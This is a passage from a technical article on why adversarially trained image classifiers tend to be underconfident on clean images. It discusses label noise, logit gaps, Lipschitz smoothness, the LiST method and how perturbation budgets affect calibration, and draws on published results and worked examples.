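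Networks are also non-linear. An attack lowers every margin of a linear classifier equally, but it can lower a network's margin a lot on one image and hardly at all on another. The correction for clean images therefore differs from image to image, so no single temperature corrects them all exactly.

The assumption of unlimited data matters most, because removing it can reverse the result. Bhagoji and colleagues show this with a graph that joins two training images of different classes if both can be perturbed into the same image. At that shared point, the probabilities of the two classes cannot add up to more than one, so a classifier cannot be confident and correct for both images there. Unjoined images have no such limit. If no training images are joined, a flexible enough classifier can be correct and fully confident on every attacked training image, and lowering its confidence on clean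 ones would not reduce the loss.

For linear classifiers and normally distributed data, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find a threshold for the number of training examples per feature. Below it, some linear classifier almost certainly gets every training example right even under attack. Scaling up that classifier's weights then always lowers the loss, so no finite weight length minimizes it and the formula for T no longer applies.

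*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) studies this regime when some labels are wrong. With many more features than examples and a moderate budget, adversarial training fits even the wrong labels, yet the error on new clean data can approach the share of wrong labels, η. As the weights grow, confidence approaches 100% while accuracy approaches 1 − η. The classifier therefore ends up slightly overconfident on clean inputs, even though it was trained on attacked ones.

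Neural networks seem to fall between these two cases. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found that late in adversarial training the logits become large on training images but stay mostly small on test images, so the network fits its training set without becoming equally confident on new images. Many robust models never reach that stage because their developers keep an earlier checkpoint. Wu and colleagues, for example, keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on attacked validation images.

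### Calibration on attacked images

If the basic explanation is right, a robust network should be better calibrated on the attacked images it trained on than on clean ones. There is little direct evidence for this because most measurements use held-out images, on which a network is less accurate under attack than it is on attacked training images.

Wu and colleagues compared the outputs of a robust ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and on the same images after a ten-step PGD attack. Average entropy was high in both cases, and the attack changed the outputs much less than it changed a standard network's. This supports part of the explanation, since the network treats clean images much as it treats attacked ones. But accuracy is far lower under attack, so confidence that hardly changes cannot match accuracy in both cases. If mean confidence were 65% in both, it would be about 18 points below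 the clean accuracy of 82.5% and about 16 points above the 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger attack than ten-step PGD. A robust network could therefore be underconfident on clean held-out images and overconfident on attacked ones.

Temperatures fitted on attacked images also support this explanation. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) adversarially trained networks and then chose a temperature that minimised cross-entropy on attacked validation images. The values were 1.47 for CIFAR-10, 1.53 for CIFAR-100 and 1.23 for Tiny-ImageNet. All three are above one, which indicates overconfidence, whereas the best clean temperature for most of the robust CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench is below one. The clean value is lower, as the explanation predicts, but in the ideal case the value for attacked images would be exactly one. The comparison is loose because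 the models differ and because Dong and colleagues fitted the temperature together with a second parameter that mixes the network's output with the original label.

Grabinski and colleagues found that robust models are better calibrated than standard ones under slight domain shifts, where images differ somewhat from the training data. This is consistent with robust models being underconfident on clean images. Such a model can lose some accuracy before its confidence becomes too high, unlike a standard model that is already overconfident. The finding compares robust models with standard ones, so it does not establish that a robust model is better calibrated on shifted images than on clean ones.

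### Labels that no longer fit the image

A perturbed image keeps the original's one-hot label, which puts all the probability on one class. Dong and colleagues argue that this label is partly wrong because the perturbation can make the image more ambiguous. If the correct probability of "cat" for a perturbed cat picture is only 90%, labelling every such picture "cat" is equivalent to mislabelling about 10% of them.

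They prove a lower bound on this label noise for a perturbation made in a single gradient step. Apart from a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it is

label noise ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (c/L) − (ε²/4) · C

where q is the average true probability of the labelled class on clean images. L limits how fast that probability changes near an image, and c and C are lower and upper bounds on its curvature. For small budgets the guaranteed noise grows with ε, and it vanishes if every clean image is unambiguous. The proof needs c to be positive. That fails in the one-feature example wherever the labelled class has a probability above one half, although the perturbation makes inputs more ambiguous there too. The bound therefore covers only some of the cases in which the labels no longer fit.

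The one-feature example connects label noise to underconfidence. At x = 1, 95.3% of clean inputs belong to class +1, compared with 88.1% of attacked inputs. The attacked inputs labeled +1 moved there from 1.5, while those labeled −1 moved there from 0.5, where class −1 is much more common than at 1. Since both kept their labels, the training data at x = 1 contain more −1 labels than clean data would. A classifier that averages over these labels learns to give class +1 a probability of 88.1%, which is too low for a clean input at x = 1. With unlimited data, the label-mismatch account and the basic explanation describe the same effect.

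A large network trained on a finite set can memorise noisy labels instead of averaging over them. Dong and colleagues focus mainly on this case and use label noise to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls as training continues. To separate the effect of the labels from that of adversarial training itself, they adversarially perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, kept the original labels, and trained a network on that fixed set in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbation budget was 16/255, but not when the images were unperturbed or had much larger random Gaussian noise (80/255). This supports their account of overfitting, but memorised one-hot labels push confidence up, so the experiment does not explain why confidence on clean test images is low.

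Several groups have replaced one-hot labels with softer ones, which spread some probability over other classes. Dong and colleagues mix the original label with the rescaled predictions of an earlier robust network. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the drop in accuracy under attack late in training from 5.9 points to 0.25. Wu and colleagues take the soft labels from a running average of the network's weights, which reduced the drop from 5.6 points to 3.2. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate them from the overlaps between training images and report that they help at some attack budgets. These results concern accuracy, and softer labels do not necessarily make a network more confident on clean images. If a network gives similar outputs on clean and attacked images, softer labels for attacked images could lower its clean confidence further.

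Stutz and colleagues avoid this by giving clean and attacked images different targets. Half of each training batch is clean and keeps its one-hot labels. For the attacked half, the target moves towards equal probabilities for all classes as the perturbation grows. The weight that remains on the original label is

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value and ρ sets how quickly the weight falls. With ρ = 10 and ten classes, a perturbation of a tenth of the budget already lowers the target for the correct class to 0.41, and at the full budget it is 0.1. The network learns to be confident on clean images and unsure on attacked ones, so a user can reject attacked images by their low confidence. Ordinary adversarial training has a different aim, which is to classify attacked images correctly, and it gives the network no comparable reason to separate its confidence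 on the two.

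## Smaller logits and smoother outputs

Adversarially trained networks have smaller logits than standard networks, and their outputs change less when the image changes. Both are common explanations for low confidence. Citing smaller logits nearly restates the problem, because a network with small logit gaps is unconfident by definition, and it doesn't explain why the gaps are small. Smoothness could be a real cause, since a function that changes slowly cannot confidently assign two similar images to different classes. Whether this limits real networks depends on where they are smooth and how large their logits are overall.

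### Logits in robust networks

Seguin and colleagues compared the logits of ResNet-18 networks after standard and adversarial training, with three random seeds for each. The adversarial training used ten PGD steps, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. They measured accuracy under attack with the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
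|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5% | 0.0% | 76.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% | 49.1% | 19.3% |

In the standard networks, the largest logit had a high average and a roughly symmetric distribution across images. In the robust networks, its average was much lower and its distribution had a long tail of larger values. The gap between the two largest logits was most often close to zero in the robust networks, and few gaps were above five. With ten classes, a gap of zero limits confidence to at most 50%, and a gap of five puts it between 94.3% and 99.3%, so few of the robust networks' predictions were near certainty.

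The robust networks in the table come from epoch 40 of 200, before the first learning-rate cut. Their unfinished training may explain some of the difference in logits, but probably not most of it, because the standard networks developed large gaps much sooner.

The two kinds of network also differed in which images they were confident about. Seguin and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images of each class by confidence and counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the possible range. On average, 11.8% of images differed this much between a standard and a robust network, compared with about 1.1% between two robust networks. Two unrelated rankings would give 25%. The robust networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, while the standard networks were confident about a more varied set of images.

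A change in the overall size of the logits cannot explain this reordering, because shrinking all of a network's logits by the same factor does not change how images rank by their top logit. Seguin and colleagues got similar results when they ranked images by logits instead of probabilities, so adversarial training must change more than the scale.

### How smoothness can limit confidence

A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. A local Lipschitz constant covers only a small neighbourhood of one input. Croce and colleagues estimated the average local constant of the WideResNet-28-10 models in their CIFAR-10 collection:

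L = (1/N) Σᵢ max ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₁ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞

The maximum is over pairs of images x₁ and x₂ that both lie within 8/255 of image xᵢ. The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all the outputs, and the denominator is the largest difference in any pixel value. Croce and colleagues averaged over 256 images and used 50 steps of PGD to search for the pair with the largest ratio around each. The search can miss that pair, so it may underestimate L.

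They applied the formula to the whole network and to its layers up to a given depth. The standard model was the least smooth at every layer. In a larger set of robust models with various architectures, the constant at the output was clearly related to accuracy under attack.

A short calculation connects smoothness to confidence. Let m(x) be the logit of class a minus the logit of class b, and suppose that m changes at a rate of at most L. Take one image of each class, a distance d apart, and suppose the network ranks the two classes correctly for both. Then m is positive at the first image and negative at the second, and it can change by at most Ld between them:

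m(x₁) + |m(x₂)| ≤ L·d

The two gaps add up to at most Ld, so the smaller one is at most Ld/2. With L = 16 and d = 0.25, the smaller gap is at most 2, and the image with that gap has a two-class confidence of at most 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Other classes can only lower this confidence. For both images to reach 95% confidence, L would have to be at least 23.6.

If a network usually classifies such pairs correctly, a low enough L makes it underconfident about them. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about the true class probabilities. Where these change sharply between nearby images, a network with a low Lipschitz constant can only learn a flattened version of them.

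The bound requires L to hold along the whole line between the two images, but the measurements by Croce and colleagues cover only the neighbourhood within 8/255 (about 0.031) of each image. For two images 0.25 apart, the two neighbourhoods together cover about a quarter of the line. A network's m could be +10 throughout the first neighbourhood and −10 throughout the second, and change only in between, at a rate of about 107. The network's local constant would then be zero at both images, and it would resist every attack within the budget while still classifying both images with almost full confidence.

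A network can therefore be robust to small perturbations without having low confidence. The local measurements show that robust networks are smoother where attacks take place, but not that this smoothness lowers their confidence.

### Separating scale from smoothness

Another problem with the raw Lipschitz constant L is that multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies L by that number and changes the confidence without moving any decision boundary. Dividing a standard network's logits by 100 would divide L by 100 and sharply lower the network's confidence, but every adversarial image that fooled it before would still fool it.

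Chiron and colleagues express this in terms of the certified radius, a distance within which no ℓ2 perturbation can change a correct prediction:

R = M / (√2 · L)

Here M is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector. The √2 appears because the difference between two logits can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector. Dividing all logits by a temperature T divides both M and L by T, so R stays the same.

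Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, derived a similar ratio for ℓ∞ attacks. They treated the network as linear near each image and asked how large a perturbation must be to make class b overtake the correct class a:

smallest perturbation ≈ (z_a − z_b) / ‖∇z_a − ∇z_b‖₁

The formula divides the logit gap by the rate at which an ℓ∞ perturbation can close it. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted that 55.0% of images would survive attacks with a budget of 8/255, and 55.6% to 56.2% did. It was much less accurate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the budget is 0.3 of the pixel range. For an adversarially trained network there, it predicted 56.7%, but the measured figure was 95%.

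Adversarial training reduced both the logit gap and the rate at which a perturbation can close it, but it reduced the rate far more. In an invented example, a standard network has a gap of 10 and a rate of 1,000, so a perturbation of 0.01 (2.6/255) is enough to change the prediction. A robust network has a gap of 2 and a rate of 50, so the perturbation must be 0.04 (10/255). The robust network therefore withstands perturbations four times as large, although its two-class confidence is 88%, compared with almost 100% for the standard network.

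The ratio also explains two findings from Seguin and colleagues that seem to conflict. Robust networks have smaller gaps than standard ones, yet within a robust network, the images with large gaps are the most likely to still be classified correctly after an attack. A larger gap usually means a larger ratio within one network, but the denominators differ so much between networks that gaps alone are a poor guide to which network is more robust.

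Even in a standard network, confidence is an imperfect guide to an image's distance from a decision boundary. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted test images by the size of the smallest perturbation they found that changed the prediction, in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. Average confidence rose with perturbation size, but accuracy rose faster. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks tended to be most overconfident about the images closest to a boundary.

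Croce and colleagues removed the effect of scale by dividing each output vector by its length before computing L. All the robust models then had values of L of the same order of magnitude at every layer. Without this normalization, two of the most robust models were among the least smooth in the middle layers, possibly because they use a different activation function. Croce and colleagues describe the standard model as the least smooth in a passage that covers both measures, so large outputs alone do not seem to explain its lack of smoothness.

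The loss, rather than either ratio, determines how large the gaps themselves should be. Suppose two images have correct-class gaps of 2.8 and 1.05, and an attack lowers each by 1.5, to 1.3 and −0.45. The network classifies both clean images correctly but gets the second wrong under attack. With two classes, the total cross-entropy on the attacked images is 1.18. Doubling all the logits raises it to 1.31, because the loss on the misclassified image grows, and halving them raises it to 1.23. The current scale is thus about right for the attacked images. At this scale, the mean confidence on the clean images is only 84%, although both predictions are correct.

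This is the mechanism behind the one-feature example in the previous section, and Shafahi and colleagues explain the smaller gaps the same way. On this account, smaller logits are part of the low confidence, not a separate cause of it.

### Whether small gaps protect a network

Seguin and colleagues argue that small gaps play a stronger role. In an appendix, they develop a three-step analytical model in which large gaps make a network vulnerable.

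1. For each training image, they keep the network's largest logit and its class, and replace the other logits with values that minimise the cross-entropy. The calculation assumes that the other logits are small in comparison with the largest.
2. They estimate how the logits respond to a small change in the image by fitting a linear map from the training images to these replacement logits.
3. They apply a single gradient step as the attack and calculate how much the gap shrinks on a correctly classified image.

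If G is the gap on correctly classified training images, H the gap on misclassified ones and e the share misclassified, the result is

change in gap = −[ (1 − e)·Ω₁·G² + e·Ω₂·H² ] − (a further term that vanishes when e = 0)

Ω₁ and Ω₂ are positive coefficients that grow with the attack's size. If e is zero and Ω₁ is 0.1, a gap of 2 shrinks by 0.4, or 20%, while a gap of 8 shrinks by 6.4, or 80%. A network that fits its training set perfectly with large gaps should therefore be more fragile than one that makes some training errors but keeps its gaps small.

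The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay fixed as the gaps grow, which is false if the gaps grow only because all the logits are scaled up. Multiplying every logit by four turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 8. With two classes, the attack's direction stays the same and its effect on the logits also grows by four, so it reduces the gap by 1.6 instead of 0.4, which is still 20%. The model may describe how networks differ after different kinds of training, but it does not establish that shrinking the logits makes a network robust.

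Measurements by Seguin and colleagues also give the model weak support. For misclassified images, the replacement logits exist only if the largest logit is above 3.5, and the measurements show that the largest logit in robust networks averages close to 3.5. The support is weak because the model's threshold is a minimum for misclassified images, not an average.

Experiments that shrink the logits directly give a clearer answer. Shafahi and colleagues tried two methods. Label smoothing limits the gap through softer targets, and logit squeezing adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the loss:

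loss = cross-entropy + β·‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the length of all the logits in a training batch, taken as one long vector, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

On MNIST, label smoothing alone made the network slightly less robust. It reduced the rate at which an attack could close the gap between the correct digit's logit and the others, but it shrank the gap even more. With smoothing of 0.75, the target is 0.325 for the correct digit and 0.075 for each of the others, so a network that fits the targets exactly has a gap of only 1.5. Logit squeezing with β = 2 gave an accuracy of only 64% on clean images and zero under a 40-step PGD attack.

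Both methods seemed to work much better when Shafahi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images. With noise, the same squeezing penalty gave 97.2% accuracy on clean MNIST images and 76.1% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, they reported about 50% accuracy under iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training, and proposed the combination as a replacement that needs less computation. Later work that Seguin and colleagues cite found that label smoothing hides the gradients that attacks rely on and resists only a few kinds of attack. It also cast doubt on logit squeezing.

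Qin and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered the clean ECE of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 2.5% to 1.1%, so a method can improve calibration without providing robustness.

Seguin and colleagues tested the role of logit size more directly with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. They trained the students only on clean images. One group learned from a robust teacher's unaltered logits. Another learned from hybrid targets, which reassigned the robust teacher's logits for each image to classes in the order that a standard teacher ranked them. The hybrid targets therefore kept the small logits and the small gaps between them.

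| Student's targets on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher's logits | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Only the top logit kept in place, the others shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values, standard teacher's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The hybrid students had no robustness. The robustness the other students learned depended on which classes the robust teacher scored as plausible for each image, including the classes it wrongly ranked first. The student needed the seven largest logits to be on the same classes as the teacher's to reach 99% of the robustness that exact copying gave. This is good evidence that small logits alone do not make a network robust.

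Large logits can also make a network look robust when it isn't. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained standard ResNet-50 networks with the logits divided by a temperature during training but not during testing. At the usual temperature of 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.3% on clean images and zero under a 20-step PGD attack. At a temperature of 100, it was 95.1% on clean images and 94.3% under the same attack.

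These networks were not really robust. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the networks remained vulnerable to targeted attacks, which push the image towards one chosen wrong class. They attribute the apparent robustness partly to weak gradients and partly to gradients that point towards all the wrong classes at once. The scale of the logits probably contributes. A network trained at a temperature of 100 needs a gap of 300 between its raw logits to get the effect of a gap of 3. Without division by the temperature, the wrong classes then have probabilities of about e⁻³⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow.

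### Networks with a set Lipschitz constant

Chiron and colleagues built networks whose Lipschitz constant they could set in advance. They limited each layer's constant, and the product of these limits bounds the whole network's constant. Unlike the local measurements in RobustBench, this bound holds everywhere, so it restricts confidence between classes.

Modified ResNet-18 networks were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with several fixed values of L. Other networks were trained with LiST, which adjusts L during training. After each epoch, LiST fits a temperature T on held-out images and divides L by T. This lowers L when the network is overconfident and raises it when the network is underconfident. L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

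The table includes the adversarially trained network from the same experiments, which had no limit on L. The attacks come from AutoAttack, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Mean confidence is calculated from the accuracy and signed calibration error that Chiron and colleagues report.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Mean clean confidence | Clean ECE | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 40.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% |
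| L = 4 | 78.2% | 64.7% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 82.3% | 3.2% | 46.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 88.2% | 1.6% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 94.1% | 5.5% | 32.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 86.4% | 0.8% | 43.3% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 77.0% | 1.2% | 53.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.0% | 94.6% | 7.7% | 61.9% |

Among the fixed values of L, low ones produce underconfidence and high ones produce overconfidence, as the bound suggests. The networks with the lowest L are underconfident even though they never trained on attacked images. Enforcing smoothness everywhere can therefore cause underconfidence if the limit is strict enough.

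Training a network with a different L affects what it learns as well as how large its logits are, whereas rescaling a trained network changes only the size of its logits. The network trained with L = 1 was best calibrated when its logits were multiplied by only about 1.85, which raised its constant to about 1.85 and left its accuracy at 63%. Among networks trained with different values of L, calibration was best near L = 32, where accuracy was 87%. No single value of L therefore marks the point where underconfidence begins.

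The most useful comparison is between L = 4 and LiST with an offset of 3. The offset is subtracted from the correct class's logit during training, but not at test time, so the network has to learn to favour that class by a wider margin. The two networks have similar accuracy on clean images and under attack, but the L = 4 network is underconfident by 13.5 points, while the LiST network is almost perfectly calibrated. At this level of robustness, a network can therefore avoid underconfidence without losing much accuracy.

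LiST also gave low calibration errors on CIFAR-100 (1.6%) and Tiny-ImageNet (2.1%), although these come from single runs. None of the LiST networks were adversarially trained, so these results cannot show what lowers confidence in adversarially trained networks.

The adversarially trained network in the table is an exception to the usual pattern. It was the most robust of the eight but was overconfident on clean images by 7.6 points. It trained for 200 epochs, and long adversarial training can enlarge the logits, but Seguin and colleagues found this effect mainly on training images. The result shows that a network can withstand many attacks without having small logit gaps on clean images, though it does not overturn the surveys, which cover many more models and mostly ℓ∞ attacks.

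## How the perturbation budget and norm change the effect

If training on attacked images lowers confidence on clean ones, a larger perturbation budget should lower it further. In the one-feature example, the temperature that corrects clean inputs falls in a straight line as the budget grows. Mean confidence falls slowly at first and then faster. With μ = 1.5 and σ = 1, as before, the values are:

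| Budget ε | Best T on clean inputs | Clean accuracy | Mean clean confidence | Clean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 93.3% | 89.5% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 93.3% | 79.2% | 14.1% |

Raising the perturbation budget from 0 to 0.5 lowers confidence by about 4 points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers confidence by about 10 more. As the budget approaches 1.5, confidence approaches 50% and the ECE approaches 43%.

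Standard CIFAR-10 networks tend to be overconfident, with a best temperature above one. As the perturbation budget grows from zero, clean ECE should therefore fall towards zero and then rise again, so a network with an ECE of 3% could be overconfident or underconfident. Accuracy also falls, which partly offsets the effect of the drop in confidence.

### A sweep over training budgets

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained PreAct ResNet-18 models at seven ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and eight ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 1. They wanted to find the budget that gives the best accuracy on corrupted images, such as noisy, blurred or foggy ones. Their main test set was CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity.

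Kireev and colleagues mostly trained with a single gradient step instead of the several steps of PGD. The ℓ∞ attack changes every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, and the ℓ2 attack moves the whole image a distance ε along the gradient. At small budgets, a single step works about as well as PGD. At larger ones, a network can learn to resist the single step while remaining vulnerable to PGD, so they switched to ten steps at 8/255. The 8/255 network differs from the small-budget ones in its attack as well as its budget. The team perturbed every training image, trained for 150 epochs and kept the final network without early stopping.

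Accuracy in the ℓ2 sweep changed as follows:

| ℓ2 training budget | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, altered brightness only | 93.3% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy, all corruptions | 74.6% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Of all the corruptions, altered brightness harms the standard network (95.1% clean accuracy) least, so accuracy on brightness-altered images is a rough guide to clean accuracy. It falls steadily as the budget grows, with most of the loss at budgets above 0.2. Accuracy over all corruptions peaks at a budget of 0.1 and then drops back to about its starting value. The ℓ∞ sweep has a similar peak, with 82.7% at 1/255 and 73.8% at 8/255.

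The ECE on corrupted images tended to fall as the budget grew, in both norms. Kireev and colleagues expected this, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, its confidence is 10% and it is right 10% of the time. The same is true on clean images, so a large enough budget would lower the clean ECE too, by reducing the network's accuracy to chance.

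They reported clean ECE for the networks that did best on corrupted images, all of which were trained with small perturbation budgets. The last column shows the ECE after temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen to minimise ECE on clean test images.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted ECE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 2.9% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
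| ℓ∞, budget 1/255 | 93.3% | 3.9% | 82.7% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.1 | 93.6% | 3.7% | 83.4% | 10.5% | 5.8% |

Adversarial training raised the clean ECE by about one point, but it did not make the networks underconfident. All these networks had a best temperature above one, mostly between 1.2 and 1.5, which indicates overconfidence. If they were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which on clean images is 98.0% for the standard network and 97.2% for the ℓ∞ one. Confidence therefore fell by 0.8 points and accuracy by 1.8, so the ℓ∞ network was slightly more overconfident than the standard one. The clean ECE is 58% or 59% of the error rate in all three networks, so the extra mistakes alone would account for roughly the whole increase.

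### Clean and corrupted images compared

The same drop in confidence can improve calibration on corrupted images and worsen it on clean ones, because a network makes more mistakes on corrupted images. In this invented example, confidence falls by ten points on both kinds of image and accuracy does not change:

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before | ECE before | Confidence after | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
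| Clean | 95% | 98% | 3% | 88% | 7% |
| Corrupted | 75% | 91% | 16% | 81% | 6% |

The ECE values are based on the assumption that each gap between confidence and accuracy has the same direction at every confidence level. The network goes from slightly overconfident to clearly underconfident on clean images, while on corrupted images it stays overconfident but by much less.

At the small budgets that gave the best accuracy, ECE on corrupted images fell for a different reason. The adversarially trained networks classified 8 or 9 percentage points more of these images correctly than the standard network did, while their mean confidence seems to have been slightly higher. Adding ECE to accuracy, as above, gives a mean confidence of 91.2% for the standard network, 93.5% for the ℓ∞ network and 93.9% for the ℓ2 network.

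The rescaled values fit this explanation. Rescaling removes most of the miscalibration on clean images, so the miscalibration that remains on corrupted images comes mainly from accuracy falling further than confidence. The standard network loses 20.5 points of accuracy between clean and corrupted images, and the ℓ∞ network loses 10.6. The ℓ∞ network also has a lower rescaled ECE on corrupted images, at 6.5% compared with 11.3% for the standard network.

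Lower confidence probably did help at 8/255. The network trained at that budget was 73.8% accurate on corrupted images, slightly less than the standard network. If its ECE was no higher than the 10.8% at 1/255, as the downward trend implies, its mean confidence was at most 84.6%, at least 6 points below the estimate for the standard network.

The benefit was less consistent on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The ℓ∞ network had almost the same accuracy on corrupted images as the standard network (47.7% against 47.5%), but its ECE was higher (12.4% against 10.0%). The ℓ2 network's ECE was slightly lower than the standard network's, at 9.4%.

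Another ImageNet-100 network may actually be underconfident on clean images and overconfident on corrupted ones. It was trained with Fast PAT, which limits perturbations by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. Its clean accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 86.6% for the standard network. Temperature scaling raised its ECE on corrupted images from 8.0% to 12.7%. The most likely reason is that the network was underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature was below one and increased confidence that was already too high on corrupted images.

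### Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets

Most of the ℓ2 models in RobustBench are underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images, like the ℓ∞ models. Croce and colleagues found that most of the ℓ2 models were worse calibrated than the standard model, before and after temperature scaling. One exception, by Engstrom and colleagues, had an ECE of 1.41% before scaling, against 3.71% for the standard model. Another, by Gowal and colleagues, was marginally better after scaling, at 1.00% against 1.11%. The only overconfident models were the standard model and two trained to maximise the margin instead of using a fixed budget.

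The model by Engstrom and colleagues is not one of those two, so its small calibration error is probably slight underconfidence. Adversarial training seems to have lowered its confidence roughly enough to cancel the overconfidence that standard training produces. A low ECE in an ℓ2 model therefore doesn't rule out the drop in confidence that produces a large ECE in many ℓ∞ models.

Neither of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, allows every perturbation that the other does. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of

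(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74

which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, on the other hand, can change a single pixel value by half its range, which is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

Whether the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 budget has the larger effect depends on the network. For a linear classifier, the effect of an ℓ∞ budget is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the effect of an ℓ2 budget is ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If only one pixel value has a nonzero weight, the sum and the length are equal, and the ℓ2 budget has 16 times the effect because its ε is 16 times as large. If all 3,072 weights are the same size, the sum is 55 times the length, and the ℓ∞ budget has about 3.5 times the effect.

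Image classifiers use many pixels, which suggests that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is usually harsher than the ℓ2 budget. The accuracies of two robust WideResNet-28-10 models in RobustBench are consistent with this. AutoAttack reduces the ℓ∞ model's accuracy from 89.5% to 62.8%, a loss of 27 points, and the ℓ2 model's from 91.8% to 78.8%, a loss of 13. The models come from different papers and may differ in training method as well as norm. Still, the ℓ2 model gains less accuracy when the attack is removed, which leaves less room for underconfidence on clean images.

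Image size further complicates the comparison. RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for every ImageNet model, whatever its input resolution, because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. In a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget in ℓ∞, but it allows perturbations 3.5 times as long in ℓ2.

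### Clean calibration at different budgets

No published study seems to report clean ECE or mean confidence at several budgets while holding the rest of training fixed. Most clean measurements come from networks trained at one budget. As recently as 2026, Sournac and colleagues described the effect of adversarial training on the reliability of uncertainty estimates as underexplored.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compares standard and adversarially trained networks, using ECE bins with equal numbers of images. On CIFAR-10, a PreAct ResNet-18 had a clean ECE of 3.1% after standard training and 20.7% after adversarial training. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figures were 3.7% and 9.0%.

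These errors don't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but one of the paper's attacks helps determine which. It perturbs the image to raise the network's confidence in its prediction without changing the prediction, so accuracy stays the same. This would increase the ECE of an overconfident network, but it lowered the ECE of the adversarially trained networks from 20.7% to 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0% to 0.9% on ImageNet. Both networks must therefore have been largely underconfident on clean images. The ImageNet attack had a budget of 2/255. At 3/255 the ECE was 3.4%, presumably because the attack had pushed confidence too high.

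Ledda and colleagues measured the direction of miscalibration in more models, using a signed ECE that is positive for underconfidence. It was positive for 14 of 15 RobustBench models on CIFAR-10, with an average of 0.19, and for seven of eight on ImageNet, with an average of about 0.12. These results are better evidence of underconfidence on ImageNet than the unsigned errors in the earlier surveys, but they do not show how much of the underconfidence adversarial training caused.

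The smaller average on ImageNet, where RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget is half as large, fits the prediction that underconfidence grows with the budget. But the two datasets also differ in image size, number of classes and typical accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 models alone, the signed ECE ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, so differences in training and architecture can evidently have a large effect. Comparing unrelated models therefore cannot isolate the effect of the budget.

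The CIFAR-10 measurements with a known or usual budget are:

| Networks | Budget | Clean ECE | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Kireev and colleagues | 0 | 2.9% | Overconfident |
| ℓ∞, Kireev and colleagues | 1/255 | 3.9% | Overconfident |
| ℓ∞, Croce and colleagues | usually 8/255 | 21% on average | Mostly underconfident |
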